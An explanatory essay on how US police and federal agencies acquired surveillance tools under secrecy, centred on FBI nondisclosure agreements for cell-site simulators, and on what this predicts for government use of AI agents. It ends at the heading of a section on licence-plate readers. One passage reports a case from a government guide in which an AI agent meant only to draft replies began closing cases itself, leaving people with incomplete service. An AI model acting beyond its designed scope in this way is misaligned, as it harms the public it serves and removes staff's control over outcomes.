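# Surveillance tools adopted under nondisclosure, and what they predict for government AI agents

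## How agencies buy surveillance tools, and which laws apply

Police forces and federal agencies in the United States buy much of their surveillance equipment from private companies, including devices that locate mobile phones, cameras that log number plates, software that forecasts crime, and spyware. They have often used these tools before any court or legislature had considered them, sometimes under a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids the agency to reveal specified information. Governments are now adopting AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, and the history of the older tools is one guide to how governments may use them.

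On 5 May 2014, Baltimore police arrested Kerron Andrews for attempted murder at a home on Clifton Avenue. They had a valid arrest warrant, but his public defender could not at first find out how they had located him in a cluster of 30 to 35 apartments. A general request for evidence in July did not reveal the method. After a specific request in November, the State answered in January 2015 that it did "not possess information related to the method used". In May, a prosecutor emailed that, as she understood it, a police technical unit had used a Stingray, the best-known brand of cell-site simulator. These devices imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them and police can identify or locate the phones. *State v. Andrews* (2016), a decision of the Maryland Court of Special Appeals, describes these events and upholds the exclusion of a gun that police had found in the living-room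 couch.

Public purchasing rules and the rules on how police gather evidence might have brought the device to light sooner.

### Routes of acquisition

The most visible way for an agency to buy a surveillance tool is an open tender, in which it publishes its requirements and chooses among the offers it receives. For purchases with federal grant money, the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Guidance for Federal Grants* (2025) describes two forms. In sealed bidding, the lowest qualified bidder wins a fixed-price contract. In a request for proposals, the agency can weigh other merits against price. Both require public notice, so rival firms and reporters can read the specification, and contracts large enough to need an open tender usually come before elected officials.

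For most purchases, federal rules require a formal competition only above $350,000. Below that, an agency collects price quotes, and up to $15,000 it can buy without any. Cities set their own limits, which determine which contracts a council sees. In Denver, the limit for a council vote is $500,000. The news outlet Lookout reported that the mayor extended a contract for number-plate cameras several times without a vote by capping it at $498,500.

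A sole-source contract skips competition on the ground that only one firm can supply the product. Whether anyone outside the purchasing office sees it depends on local rules. Lexington, Kentucky, sends sole-source purchases of goods above $30,000 to its council, according to the Lexington Police Department's *Sole Source Certification* (2022). The Bloomington Commission on Sustainability and Resilience's *Meeting Packet Addendum* (2026) reproduces the paperwork for purchases by Bloomington, Indiana, from Flock Safety. Flock sells licence-plate readers, cameras that record passing number plates with the time and place and store them for search. On 21 November 2024 its chief executive wrote to the city that no other vendor offered the company's particular combination of hardware, cloud features and data handling. Four days later the city's controller approved a $50,000 purchase by email. Almost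 any proprietary product could be justified this way, since only its maker sells that exact combination. By January 2026 the city had paid Flock about $237,000 in eight payments from four different funds. In March the council passed a resolution asking the police how many cameras there were, what the contracts said and what the programme had cost.

Federal grants pay for some local surveillance tools. *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (Crump, 2016) reports $18.3 billion in awards from two Department of Homeland Security programmes between fiscal years 2003 and 2014. That money also bought training and other equipment, and few programmes record how much goes on surveillance. None of the programmes behind the paper's three case studies required local elected officials to take part. In 2008 Seattle's council authorised its police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train first responders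 for terrorist attacks, and the police department spent some $82,500 of it on a drone. Council members found out from news reports in 2012, after a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, led the Federal Aviation Administration to release a list of drone operators. Federal funders still did not require that local representatives be told about such purchases in 2021, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Democratizing Police Adoption of Surveillance Technology*.

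Donations can bypass the city budget. Police foundations, private charities that raise money for a force, buy equipment and donate it, as do wealthy individuals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns against the practice, cites the $9.4 million that the billionaire Chris Larsen gave for a San Francisco police investigation centre. Often only the donor and the force know the details. Atlanta's police foundation tried to use its private status to avoid disclosure, until a Georgia court held that public-records law covers some of its work for the police.

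A free trial may not trigger spending rules. In many places, according to EFF, a police department can run one without seeking approval from anyone outside the department. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided against paying $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, a gunshot-detection system, but kept using it when the company supplied it free. A city council can still insist on a say. The council in Tempe, Arizona, voted on a 60-day trial of three licence-plate readers that the supplier lent at no charge, ABC15's *Tempe tests Axon license plate readers amid Flock backlash* reported.

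An add-on to an existing contract is the hardest purchase to spot, because the supplier and the paperwork are already in place. Flock Nova, for example, is software that lets a police department search its video, dispatch calls, case records and other data together. San Diego police signed a contract for it in December 2025, free for the first year and $230,000 a year after that. The city has a surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires officials outside the department to approve such technology, but the police classed Nova as exempt because it would only analyse data from tools the city had already approved. The city's privacy board learned of the contract from a reporter who had obtained it through a records request, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Police say they never activated the software and no longer plan to. In Berkeley, California, staff asked the council in March 2026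 to add Nova to the city's Flock contract for up to $75,000 of grant money. The council got a vote, but the City of Berkeley (2026) agenda listed the request among at least eight authorisations in a single item.

### Legal checks on use

Approval to buy a tool differs from legal authorisation, which here means permission for the specific use from a statute, a court order or an elected body. For police, the most demanding form is a warrant, a judge's written permission to search or arrest. To get a search warrant under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, an officer must describe what they will search and swear to facts that show probable cause, a reasonable ground to believe that the search will find evidence of a crime.

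Courts can take years to decide whether using a new surveillance tool counts as a search. In 2019 police in Virginia obtained a warrant that made Google identify phones near a robbed credit union. The Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, that getting even a couple of hours of such location data is a search. By then police had served Google with thousands of such warrants a year, and Google had stopped keeping the data on its servers. The ruling will probably not help the defendant, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even a defective one (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026).

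A pen register order is much easier to get. It covers call records and similar signalling data, such as the numbers a phone dials, but not the content of calls. Under the U.S. Code (2023), an officer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a current criminal investigation, and the court "shall" then issue the order. The judge checks that the certification exists but does not weigh the facts behind it. An order lasts up to 60 days, and the court can extend it. The statute also requires the court to seal the order and bars the phone company from telling the subscriber.

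Baltimore police had used Maryland's version, which likewise asks for less than probable cause, to find Andrews. Their order covered a "Cellular Tracking Device", but the trial judge found that it did not authorise the simulator, and the appeal court held that police needed a warrant or an order that met the same standard. In 2017 the Maryland Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered another simulator case, *State of Maryland v. Robert L. Copes, Jr*. It assumed, without deciding, that using the device was a search, and allowed the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on their order.

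Once prosecutors bring charges, the Constitution requires them to give the defence any evidence favourable to the accused. Court rules on discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, require further disclosure. Discovery matters for surveillance because of the exclusionary rule, under which judges generally keep out evidence that police found through an illegal search. Defendants can't invoke the rule if they never learn of the search. Andrews's lawyer could file the motion that excluded the gun only after receiving the prosecutor's email.

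Officers can defeat this check through parallel construction, which means obtaining the same evidence again by an ordinary route so that prosecutors need not name the original source in court. In an example from Human Rights Watch's *Dark Side*, an agency learns of an offence through secret surveillance and asks a local officer to follow the suspect's car until the driver breaks a traffic rule. The agency then presents the traffic stop as the start of the case. Human Rights Watch examined records from 95 criminal cases and concluded that officials use the technique frequently, possibly daily. That estimate relies on interviews and on an anonymous drug-enforcement official who told Reuters much the same in 2013. Nobody outside government can count the cases, because the practice leaves little trace in court files when it works. For cell-site simulators, McCandless's *Stingray Confidential*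 points to records of a cruder kind of concealment, in which authorities credited the device's results to a "confidential source".

People who are not on trial can use public-records law to seek information about surveillance tools. The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and its state equivalents let anyone request government documents, subject to exemptions. Two federal exemptions often come up with surveillance tools. One protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the other protects police techniques whose disclosure could help people evade the law. States have their own versions, some narrower. An agency can black out a price list under the trade-secret exemption and an instruction manual under the police-techniques exemption, and a requester who disagrees may have to sue. Delay can also keep information from the public. Human Rights Watch sent requests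 to 22 federal agencies in January 2017 and was still waiting for final answers from many of them when it finished its report. Still, records requests and lawsuits exposed Seattle's drone and San Diego's Nova contract.

### Who imposes the secrecy

Secrecy about a tool can start with the vendor, a federal agency or the police, and the remedy depends on which. Vendors want to keep their designs and prices from competitors, so they put confidentiality clauses in contracts and claim trade secrets when someone files a records request. A city can remove the clause before it signs, provided someone outside the police department reads the contract.

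Secrecy demanded by a federal agency is harder for a city to undo, because the city council has no authority over that agency. The Intercept's *Maryland Appellate Court Rebukes Police for Concealing Use of Stingrays* (2016) reported that Baltimore's agreement with the FBI barred police from mentioning the cell-site simulator, even in court testimony, without the bureau's written approval.

Police also keep surveillance tools secret when no contract requires it. For example, a detective might leave a device out of a court application, or a department might read an exemption broadly and tell no one. A judge or council can then order disclosure, but only if they know there is something to ask about. In practice, secrecy can be both required by contract and chosen by the government. Baltimore's police could blame their silence on an agreement with the FBI, but the Maryland appeal judges observed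 that the State had entered into that agreement itself.

### What an AI agent is

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* defines AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals. Similarly, *AI Agents* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, describes systems that go beyond creating content and operate autonomously on complex tasks.

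AI agents do more without instruction than older software does. At a government service desk, a database search returns the files that match a name a clerk types in. A risk score attaches a number to each file, such as the estimated chance of fraud, and leaves the clerk to act on it. A chatbot drafts a reply when the clerk asks for one. An agent reads the incoming request, finds the file, drafts the reply and routes the case to the right office without a new instruction at each step. In the Canadian guide's version of this example, the designers intended the agent only to draft, but during a surge in requests its actions began to close cases. Some people got incomplete service, and staff had to reopen their files.

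Autonomy comes in degrees, which the guide illustrates with scheduling a meeting. At the lowest level, the software suggests times and a person sends the invitations. At the highest, it rebooks the meeting by itself when people's schedules change. The degree of autonomy matters for legal checks because a warrant application describes the search an officer intends to carry out, whereas an agent may take steps that nobody described in advance. It also matters for purchasing, because a supplier could use the add-on route to turn a search product into an agent, through a software update under the city's existing contract.

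### The expectation to test

Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI of all kinds between 2023 and 2024 (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, 2026). If agencies repeatedly used earlier tools before they had legal authorisation, they will plausibly also use agents on real cases before a statute, a court order or an elected body covers that use. Courts, legislators or the public will then learn of the use more often from outsiders, such as defence lawyers and reporters, than from the agency. By then the agent may be hard to remove because budgets, routines and other agencies depend on it, a condition known as entrenchment.

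Some findings would count against this. Agencies might publish what their agents do before switching them on, and auditors might find those lists complete. Councils and courts might decide first, as Tempe's council did with its cameras, or an agency might easily drop an agent soon after it is exposed. The comparison could also fail because a police force can hide a device in a van more easily than software that writes to the public, although an agent that works only inside police files may be harder to notice than either.

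The evidence is also skewed toward secret purchases, because tools that departments buy openly seldom lead to lawsuits or headlines. Crump picked her three cities because a news outlet or non-profit had already uncovered something there, and she cautions that such cases cannot support conclusions about cause. They are useful for learning how a department avoids review, but of little use for estimating how often departments do so. Most of the documented cases are also American. The United States has thousands of separately governed police forces, federal money that reaches them without a council's close attention, and courts and records laws that sometimes force the release of documents. Another country with fewer known cases might have less secrecy, or it might just have fewer ways of discovering it.

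## Cell-site simulators and the FBI's nondisclosure agreements

Baltimore police found Kerron Andrews with a Hailstorm, a cell-site simulator made by the Harris Corporation, a defence contractor in Florida, as the successor to its better-known StingRay. Federal agents have used such equipment since at least 1995. In the hunt for the hacker Kevin Mitnick, one device paged his phone without making it ring and another then located it, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2015). Baltimore police began using simulators in 2007. Nine years passed before a Maryland appeal court first considered whether they needed a warrant, partly because the police had promised the FBI not to describe the device to judges.

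### How the device finds a phone

A switched-on phone looks for nearby masts and registers with one, sending numbers that identify it so the network can route calls to it. A simulator broadcasts a strong signal that makes phones in range register with it instead. Older networks make this easy because they require a phone to prove its identity to the mast but don't require the mast to prove its own.

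John Haley, the detective who operated the Hailstorm in the Andrews case, explained the procedure in court in June 2015, and the Maryland Court of Special Appeals reproduced his testimony. Police first need a rough location, so Sprint, Andrews's phone company, supplied the phone's serial number and GPS coordinates accurate to within 200 to 1,600 metres. Haley went to the area, entered the serial number into the device and waited for a match. When the phone registered, a display like a clock face showed the direction of its signal and a number indicating distance. One o'clock at 80 meant he was fairly close, and one o'clock at 40 meant perhaps 20 yards.

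A cell-site simulator can draw an idle phone away from the phone company's network, but if the owner is on a call, it cannot do so until the call ends. Officers can narrow the location by taking readings on foot. In a 2010 rape case in Tallahassee, Florida, Sergeant Christopher Corbitt carried portable equipment to the doors and windows of an apartment complex until he could tell where the signal came from, according to the Daily Herald's *Police secretive about use of phone monitoring devices*.

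Police can also use a simulator to identify a suspect's phone when they know where the suspect is. They run it in several places the suspect visits and look for the one identifier that appears each time.

Either way, the device registers other people's phones. *Baltimore police often surveil cellphones amid U.S. secrecy* (Gillum and Linderman, 2015) reported testimony from another Baltimore detective, Emmanuel Cabreja, that the Hailstorm detected the identifying numbers of every phone on the target's network within about a city block. A defence lawyer in the case estimated that police had probably affected thousands of residents without their knowledge. According to the ACLU, the simulator can also disrupt nearby phones' connections to the real network.

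It is less clear whether a cell-site simulator can record calls and messages. Fortune (2016) described the Hailstorm as reputedly able to intercept calls. Haley testified that his equipment could not, and the FBI and Tallahassee police have said they do not collect content. Police censored most of the technical documents they released, so outsiders could not check these claims.

In the Andrews case, the State of Maryland argued that using the Hailstorm was not a search because the device only read an identifying number that phones transmit anyway. The trial judge thought the device forced the phone to give up information it would not otherwise have sent. The appeal court agreed, and said the device actively worked by sending a signal that could pass through the wall of a house. This made the case similar to one from 2001, in which the Supreme Court ruled that police had searched a home by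 pointing a heat sensor at it from outside.

### Harris, the FCC and the FBI

A simulator is a radio transmitter, so Harris needed authorisation for it from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In a letter of 21 March 2011, Harris Corporation (2011) asked the FCC to withhold the operator's manual, circuit diagrams, parts lists and photographs. The company argued that publishing them could let rivals copy the design, expose police techniques and endanger officers. It also asked the FCC to require, as conditions of the authorisation, that Harris sell the device only to public-safety and law-enforcement officials and that state and local agencies "advance coordinate with the FBI" before buying or using it.

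The FBI seems to have wanted these conditions. Emails obtained by the ACLU of Northern California indicate that Harris requested them because the bureau was worried about the spread of covert surveillance equipment, according to *Feds can't agree on StingRay NDA*, an article by the public-records news site MuckRock. In a June 2010 email, a Harris representative told the Commission that police would use the equipment only in emergencies, as the ACLU later pointed out to the Commission. Tallahassee police later used theirs to solve the robbery of $130 worth of marijuana.

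MuckRock dates the Commission's approval of the FBI condition to March 2012. Baltimore had signed its agreement with the FBI in August 2011, so if MuckRock's date is right, the FBI was requiring secrecy before the condition existed. By December 2012 the FBI was citing the condition as its authority, telling police in Tacoma, Washington, that "consistent with" the Commission's terms they had to complete an NDA before acquiring the equipment.

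The FCC's chief engineer, Julius Knapp, wrote in answer to a records request in 2014 that the Commission did not require police to sign any NDA with the FBI. The FBI declined to comment on another agency's statement. The condition called only for coordination, which need not involve a promise of secrecy. Nathan Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, told VICE News that the FBI had treated its power to approve sales as a power to impose the agreements. The FCC's chairman later told a senator that the Commission had essentially no authority over how state and local police used the devices, according to Law360's *FCC Says It Doesn't Control 'StingRay' Cellphone Tracking*.

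The FBI also had a private agreement with Harris, from April 2010, under which the company notified the bureau when a police force wanted to buy a cell-site simulator. In February 2013 the FBI wrote to Harris that Tacoma had an approved NDA and that the company could sell the city a restricted version of the software. The bureau could therefore probably have held up a sale without the Commission's help.

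Harris also imposed its own secrecy terms. The reporter Jennifer Portman found that Harris's NDA with Florida's state police agency barred the agency from discussing the company's products, even with other government bodies, unless Harris agreed in writing. The agency also had to notify Harris promptly if a court ordered disclosure. Other surveillance vendors, including the licence-plate reader company Vigilant Solutions, have used similar terms.

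Federal money paid for many of the devices. MuckRock's *Before they could track cell phone data* reports that Tacoma bought its first StingRay in 2007 with a Justice Department grant and spent $251,752 on an upgrade and training in March 2013, mostly from homeland security funds. Police in Washington, DC, bought theirs in 2003 with a $260,000 homeland security grant intended for counter-terrorism. It sat in a vault for more than five years because the department could not afford the training. When the department found the money in 2008, it said it aimed to arrest more fugitives, drug traffickers and violent offenders.

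### What police promised

The sheriff's office in Erie County, New York, released a complete copy of the FBI's agreement in April 2015, after the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the ACLU's state branch, sued for it and won. The six-page agreement has eleven conditions, according to MuckRock's *Full disclosure at last*.

Under the condition that most affected trials, the sheriff's office agreed not to give any information about the equipment in a civil or criminal case "beyond the evidentiary results obtained" with it, unless the FBI approved in writing. The condition covered search-warrant applications, discovery, grand jury hearings, trial testimony, appeals and even court-ordered disclosure. Without FBI approval, an officer could tell a judge that a suspect was in a particular building but not how police knew, so the judge would have little reason to suspect that a device was involved.

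The agreements also barred signatories from discussing the equipment in press releases or at public hearings. Signatories who received a records request or a court order had to notify the FBI immediately so that it had time to intervene. Baltimore's agreement required the police to warn the FBI if they suspected that a prosecutor planned to describe the technology in open court, and to get its approval before sharing details with other police forces.

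The Erie County sheriff also agreed that, at the FBI's request, he would "seek dismissal of the case" rather than use or provide information that could compromise the equipment, or let anyone else do so. A sheriff does not control prosecutions, so this committed him only to ask for dismissal. The promise was stronger in Baltimore because the State's Attorney, who decides which cases to bring, was a party to the agreement.

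These arrangements did not require anyone to consult a legislature, and legislators who asked could get a misleading answer. The Erie County sheriff told a local reporter and the county legislature that use of the device was subject to "judicial review". But NYCLU's *Erie County Sheriff Records Reveal Invasive Use of "Stingray" Technology* reported that his office had apparently obtained a court order for only one of 47 uses, and that this was a pen register order rather than a warrant. Patrick NeMoyer, the judge who ordered the records released, rejected the argument that the agreement was an internal police matter. He found that it affected the public because it told officials to hide the device's existence from them.

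### The FBI's reasons

The FBI justified the agreements by saying that publicity would help suspects escape. In an Arizona lawsuit, it quoted a passage of the agreement saying that disclosing even the existence of the equipment could let people under investigation "employ countermeasures to avoid detection" (ACLU, 2014). The copy that Washington, DC's police signed also warned that public disclosure could leave the technology "essentially useless" and endanger officers' lives.

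This argument has some merit. A suspect who knows that police can find an idle phone may switch it off, and a manual that gave the device's range or blind spots would help him further. That supports withholding technical details, but it is a much weaker reason for not telling a judge, under seal if necessary, what kind of search police intend to carry out. Wessler also argued that the FBI could not treat the simulator as a sensitive national security tool while letting local police use it to find stolen phones. The strongest evidence against the FBI's prediction is that police forces and federal agencies continued to buy and use the device after newspapers had described it in detail by 2015.

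The officials who managed the equipment also judged whether it needed to be kept secret. Hansen (2016), who headed the FBI unit that develops and deploys tracking technology, told a court that his duties included advising on whether a tool qualified for protection as law-enforcement sensitive.

In May 2015, after months of press coverage, the FBI offered a milder reading of the agreement. Spokesman Christopher Allen said the agreement did not prevent police from disclosing that they had used a simulator. The bureau would ask for a case to be dismissed only as a "last resort" and had never done so, according to HeraldNet's *FBI clarifies rules on cellphone-tracking devices* (2015).

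The first claim is hard to reconcile with the text, which prohibits "any information" about the equipment beyond its results. The second may well be true. The Intercept's *FBI Chooses Secrecy Over Locking Up Criminals* (2016) refers to press reports that the bureau told prosecutors in New York and Florida to offer a deal or drop a case, but the detailed accounts of the Florida case describe no such instruction. Police and prosecutors could act on the clause without being told to by the FBI. John Sawicki, a lawyer who represented several defendants in Tallahassee, called it "a little disingenuous" for the bureau to make officers sign such terms and then point out that none had asked whether they had to follow them.

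### The effect in court

In most cases the agreement had its effect before trial, when police applied for a pen register order. In Andrews's case, the Baltimore detective who applied for the order certified that he would locate Andrews by "learning the numbers, locations and subscribers" of the phones in contact with his. That describes a request for phone company records, but officers used a transmitter outside an apartment. The order allowed police to "initiate a signal" to find the phone, but the application did not explain where the signal would come from. The appeal court concluded that police had apparently sought this order instead of a warrant because of the NDA.

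A newspaper investigation found that judges in Tacoma had also unknowingly approved the use of a StingRay, in almost 200 cases. The judges then made police disclose the device in their applications.

Defence lawyers sometimes detected the simulator because the phone records could not explain the arrest. In March 2013 an 18-year-old in Tallahassee, Tadrae McKenzie, and two friends used BB guns to rob a small-time marijuana dealer. Police got a court order for data from Verizon's masts, and two days after the robbery they were waiting outside the house where McKenzie was staying. Sawicki mapped the mast data and found that it pointed only to three broad areas of the city. When the defence questioned the investigator, he mentioned another officer's work and said, "I don't know the magic behind it." That officer, Corbitt, admitted using a simulator but said that an NDA with the FBI stopped him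 from explaining it.

McKenzie's lawyer then asked the court to make police produce the device, and on 2 December 2014 Judge Frank Sheffield ordered them to. Two days before Corbitt was due to bring it to court, prosecutors offered a deal. McKenzie had faced at least four years in prison for robbery with a deadly weapon. He pleaded guilty to a minor offence and got six months' probation. Because of the deal, police did not have to show the device, and the judge had no reason to rule on whether they had needed a warrant. Deals like this can allow a technology to stay in use for years without a court setting a precedent.

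In a Baltimore court in November 2014, a defence lawyer asked Haley about the equipment police had used to find a robbery suspect. Haley cited the FBI agreement. "You don't have a nondisclosure agreement with the court," Judge Barry Williams told him, and ordered him to answer. Prosecutors withdrew the evidence rather than have him comply. The following April, Cabreja testified that the agreement instructed him to withhold evidence from prosecutors and the court even if a judge ordered him to produce it. He had received a subpoena the day before to bring the device to court but ignored it.

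Two months later Haley gave the description of the Hailstorm on which the Andrews ruling rests. The FBI had by then issued its milder reading of the agreement, though the appeal court could not tell whether the bureau had approved his testimony. The judges criticized the agreement severely, reasoning that a court must weigh how intrusive a search is and cannot do so if police may not tell it how the search works. The secrecy also hurt the prosecution. Once a defendant shows that police searched without a warrant, the State has to justify the search, and Maryland offered only Haley's short account. When its lawyers then argued that the trial judge had misunderstood the machine, they had no evidence of how it worked.

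The court refused to excuse the officers on the ground that they had relied on an order in good faith, because the same officers who carried out the unlawful search had used its results to get the warrant for the apartment. Andrews's arrest still stood, because police already had a warrant for it, and so did the seizure of the phone in his pocket.

The secrecy extended to court files. In 2014 the ACLU asked police in Sarasota, Florida, for a detective's applications to use a simulator, and the department made an appointment for the group to inspect them. The city cancelled hours beforehand. The US Marshals Service, a federal agency that hunts fugitives, had told police that it owned the records because it had sworn in the detective as a special deputy. Marshals drove from Tampa and took the files, according to the ACLU's *U.S. Marshals Seize Local Cops' Cell Phone Tracking Files* (2014).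 The county court had no copies, apparently because the detective had brought each application to a judge on paper and left with the signed original.

A judge later told the government to return sealed copies to the court. The state court nevertheless ruled that the requested files were federal or possibly judicial records, neither of which Florida's records law covers. In January 2015 a federal court upheld the state court's dismissal of the case, according to ACLU of Florida's *ACLU v. City of Sarasota*. MuckRock's *Florida police records shows extensive use of cellular surveillance* reported that the Sarasota police records eventually released never name the device. They look like ordinary requests to record the numbers of calls.

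### How often police used it

Figures from four police forces allow a rough comparison. Each yearly average below is a force's total divided by the number of years that total covers.

| Police force | Period | Total | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 2007 to April 2015 | about 4,300 deployments | over 500 | Gillum and Linderman |
| Tallahassee | mid-2007 to early 2014 | 250 investigations | about 40 | Daily Herald |
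| Erie County | May 2010 to October 2014 | 47 uses | about 11 | NYCLU |
| Sarasota | January 2012 to June 2014 | 34 applications and orders | about 14 | ACLU of Florida |

The table's totals count different things, so they are a better guide to scale than to rank. Baltimore's figure comes from Cabreja's testimony. He also said that he had used the equipment himself 600 to 800 times in two years, which fits the total if use had grown over time. The Baltimore Sun briefly reported more than 25,000 uses, then retracted that number and returned to 4,300, according to The Verge's *Baltimore police have used secret cellphone interceptors more than 4,300 times*. The 4,300 figure covers uses with a court order, so the true total may be higher.

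Tallahassee's numbers are harder to reconcile. In 2010 Corbitt testified that police had used the device 200 or more times in a little over three years. The department later gave the ACLU a list of 250 investigations, which would leave only about 50 for the following three and a half years. Either use fell sharply or, more plausibly, Corbitt was counting deployments and the department was counting cases.

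Fewer people went to prison on this evidence than some reports implied. The Intercept wrote that 2,000 convictions in Baltimore could be overturned. Fortune reported that nearly 2,000 investigations had involved a simulator, and that the public defender had identified 200 people imprisoned on evidence that was now questionable.

Counts of the police forces that owned simulators are also easy to misread. USA Today found 25 in December 2013, and the ACLU had found 43 by the following summer and 48 by early 2015. The counts rose as researchers identified more agencies, some of which had owned their devices for years. Ownership does not prove use either. One New York agency with a $200,000 device reported no records of using it, which left the NYCLU unsure whether the agency kept no records or had never used the device. The second explanation is plausible, since Washington, DC's device sat in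 a vault for five years.

Some uses of cell-site simulators were not troubling. Erie County's deployments included a search for an 87-year-old man with dementia, according to The Century Foundation's *5 Things We Learned from Erie County's Stingray Surveillance Ruling*. Police do not need a warrant in a real emergency like that one, and the search does not strengthen the case for secrecy.

### How it came to light

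The first sustained exposure of cell-site simulators came from Daniel Rigmaiden, a defendant working on his own case. Federal agents arrested him in 2008 for filing fraudulent tax returns to collect the refunds, and he could not tell how they had traced his wireless data card to his home. The order authorising the tracking did not mention a simulator. Gizmodo's *How a Jailbird Con Artist Uncovered a Secret FBI Surveillance Tool* describes how he searched through government documents from jail, worked out what the agents had used and alerted the ACLU.

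Courthouse News reported that the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported Rigmaiden's motion, arguing that the government could not get a judge's approval for a search with a device "it never explained to the magistrate". In a 2012 order in *United States v. Rigmaiden*, the judge weighed his need for technical information against a legal privilege that protects sensitive police methods, and let the government keep the details of the equipment secret. The judge later refused to exclude the evidence. Rigmaiden pleaded guilty in 2014 and was sentenced to time served. By then, his research had given other defence lawyers and reporters the name of the device and an idea of what to ask for.

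The agreement became public piece by piece. In October 2013 the FBI released its standard version to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group that had sued for it, but withheld three of the six pages and blacked out even the title. In April 2014 an FBI official defending against a records lawsuit in Tucson, Arizona, confirmed that the agreements existed and quoted parts of them. That September Tacoma police gave a requester, Phil Mocek, a copy with the title and opening paragraph readable, which let MuckRock recognise the FBI's earlier release as the same document. The Minneapolis Star Tribune obtained a copy that December with six of the eleven conditions visible, and Erie County's complete text became public four months later.

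The FBI's use of a standard form made the terms harder to keep secret. Every signatory held roughly the same document, so readers could fill in the gaps by comparing copies that different forces had censored differently, and a ruling by one judge in Buffalo could in effect make the terms public for the whole country. The bureau fought requests for the agreements one at a time. Its intervention delayed VICE News's request to Washington, DC's police, who released a partly censored agreement only after two years and an appeal to the mayor's office.

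### After exposure

On 3 September 2015, four months after the FBI's statement on the agreements, the Justice Department issued a seven-page policy on simulators that covered the FBI. *New federal requirements on cellphone surveillance* (Tucker, 2015) reported that the policy required the department's agencies to routinely get a search warrant before using a simulator. The policy also required them to describe the technique to the judge, delete bystanders' data on a fixed schedule and never collect the content of calls or messages. The Department of Homeland Security adopted similar rules the next month.

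The Washington Times (2015) noted that the policy did not bind state and local police when they used their own devices, although nearly all of them had needed the FBI's approval to buy one. The policy allowed exceptions for emergencies and covered only criminal investigations. National security cases went through a separate secret court under rules that the department promised to keep consistent, but emptywheel's *The Loopholes in DOJ's New Stingray Policy* (2015) doubted that it would. Because the policy was not a statute, the department could rewrite it without asking Congress.

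States acted more firmly on their own police. In spring 2015, Virginia became the first to explicitly require a warrant for simulators, according to Privacy SOS. Washington State followed in May with a law that requires police to tell the judge the type of device, the target's number and the area they will cover, and to delete data from anyone else's phone. By January 2017 eleven states had taken some action, but Florida, where the Tallahassee and Sarasota cases took place, had not.

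Congress investigated cell-site simulators but did not pass a law on them. In December 2016 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform reported that the Justice Department owned 310 simulators and Homeland Security 124, and that together they had spent about $95 million on them in five years. The committee recommended a federal law and urged agencies to replace the NDAs with agreements that required candour with courts. Members introduced a bill with a warrant requirement in 2021, but that Congress ended without passing it.

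Appeals courts disagreed about what should happen to evidence police had already gathered with simulators. In November 2016 a federal appeals court heard the case of a Milwaukee man whom police had used a simulator to find, without mentioning it to the judge who approved the tracking. The majority upheld his conviction because police had a warrant to arrest him and caught him in public. In September 2017 the District of Columbia's highest court reversed a conviction in a sexual assault and robbery case. It held that Washington police had needed a warrant to use the device, and it did not accept that they had acted in good faith.

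In April 2016, a month after the Andrews ruling, a Baltimore judge reluctantly excluded key evidence in the murder case against Robert Copes because police had used a simulator without a warrant. In July 2017 the Maryland Court of Appeals ruled 4–3 that the evidence was admissible because police had acted in good faith. That ruling sharply reduced the value of the public defender's review of old cases, since a prisoner could now prove that police had hidden the device and still lose.

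Andrews also sued the Baltimore police for damages. In 2020, six years after his arrest, a federal appeals court still lacked basic facts about how the Hailstorm worked, so it sent the case back and told the police to provide more information (Techdirt, *Appeals Court Tells Baltimore PD To Start Coughing Up Information*). The Supreme Court has ruled on location data that companies hold, most recently in June 2026, but not on cell-site simulators.

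The FBI's nondisclosure agreements continued in a narrower form. According to released FBI correspondence, an official at another agency accepted nondisclosure terms by email a month after the 2015 policy because a fugitive case was too urgent to wait for a signature on paper. When the ACLU asked the bureau in 2021 whether it still used such agreements, the FBI would neither confirm nor deny that it had any relevant records until the group sued. The files it then released include terms from May 2020 for a force that wanted to borrow the FBI's equipment, but no sign that the bureau demanded secrecy after 2018 from forces buying their own.

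Those terms are in one respect worse than Erie County's. The borrowing agency had to treat the results as "FOR LEAD PURPOSES ONLY" and could not use them as primary evidence in affidavits or at trial. It also had to confirm the target's location by "additional and independent investigative means" that a court would admit. This made parallel construction a condition of help, and it resembles the instructions given to police who used Hemisphere, a phone-records programme. The 2015 policy required federal agents to be open with the judge who approves the search, but a defendant sees the evidence that police bring to trial, and these terms were designed to keep the simulator out of it.

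The main supplier, Harris (L3Harris Technologies since a 2019 merger), announced that it would stop selling simulators to state and local police. In 2020 the reporters Dell Cameron and Dhruv Mehrotra found that police were turning to Tactical Support Equipment, which sells devices made by the Canadian firm Octasic. Police had trained operators and built the technique into their investigations, and they replaced the equipment rather than abandon the method. The method had become entrenched, and its use did not depend on any one vendor.

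Federal agencies also broke the new rules. In February 2023 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the Secret Service and the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not always obtained the court orders the law required when they used simulators in emergencies. The pen register statute lets agents start at once in an emergency if they apply for an order within 48 hours. ICE had also used the devices without an approved privacy assessment. The rules had been public for more than seven years, but it took an internal auditor with access to case files to establish that agents were not following them.

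ICE has since used simulators to look for people it wants to deport. In September 2025 Forbes reported, based on a court file, that agents had used one in Utah to look for a man whom the government had ordered to leave the country in 2023. The agents had asked a judge for a warrant and told him what device they would use. The following month TechCrunch reported that ICE had agreed in May to pay about $825,000 for vehicles fitted with simulators. It found the purchase in federal contract records, which described the vehicles by name.

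## Licence-plate readers: Vigilant Solutions and Flock Safety

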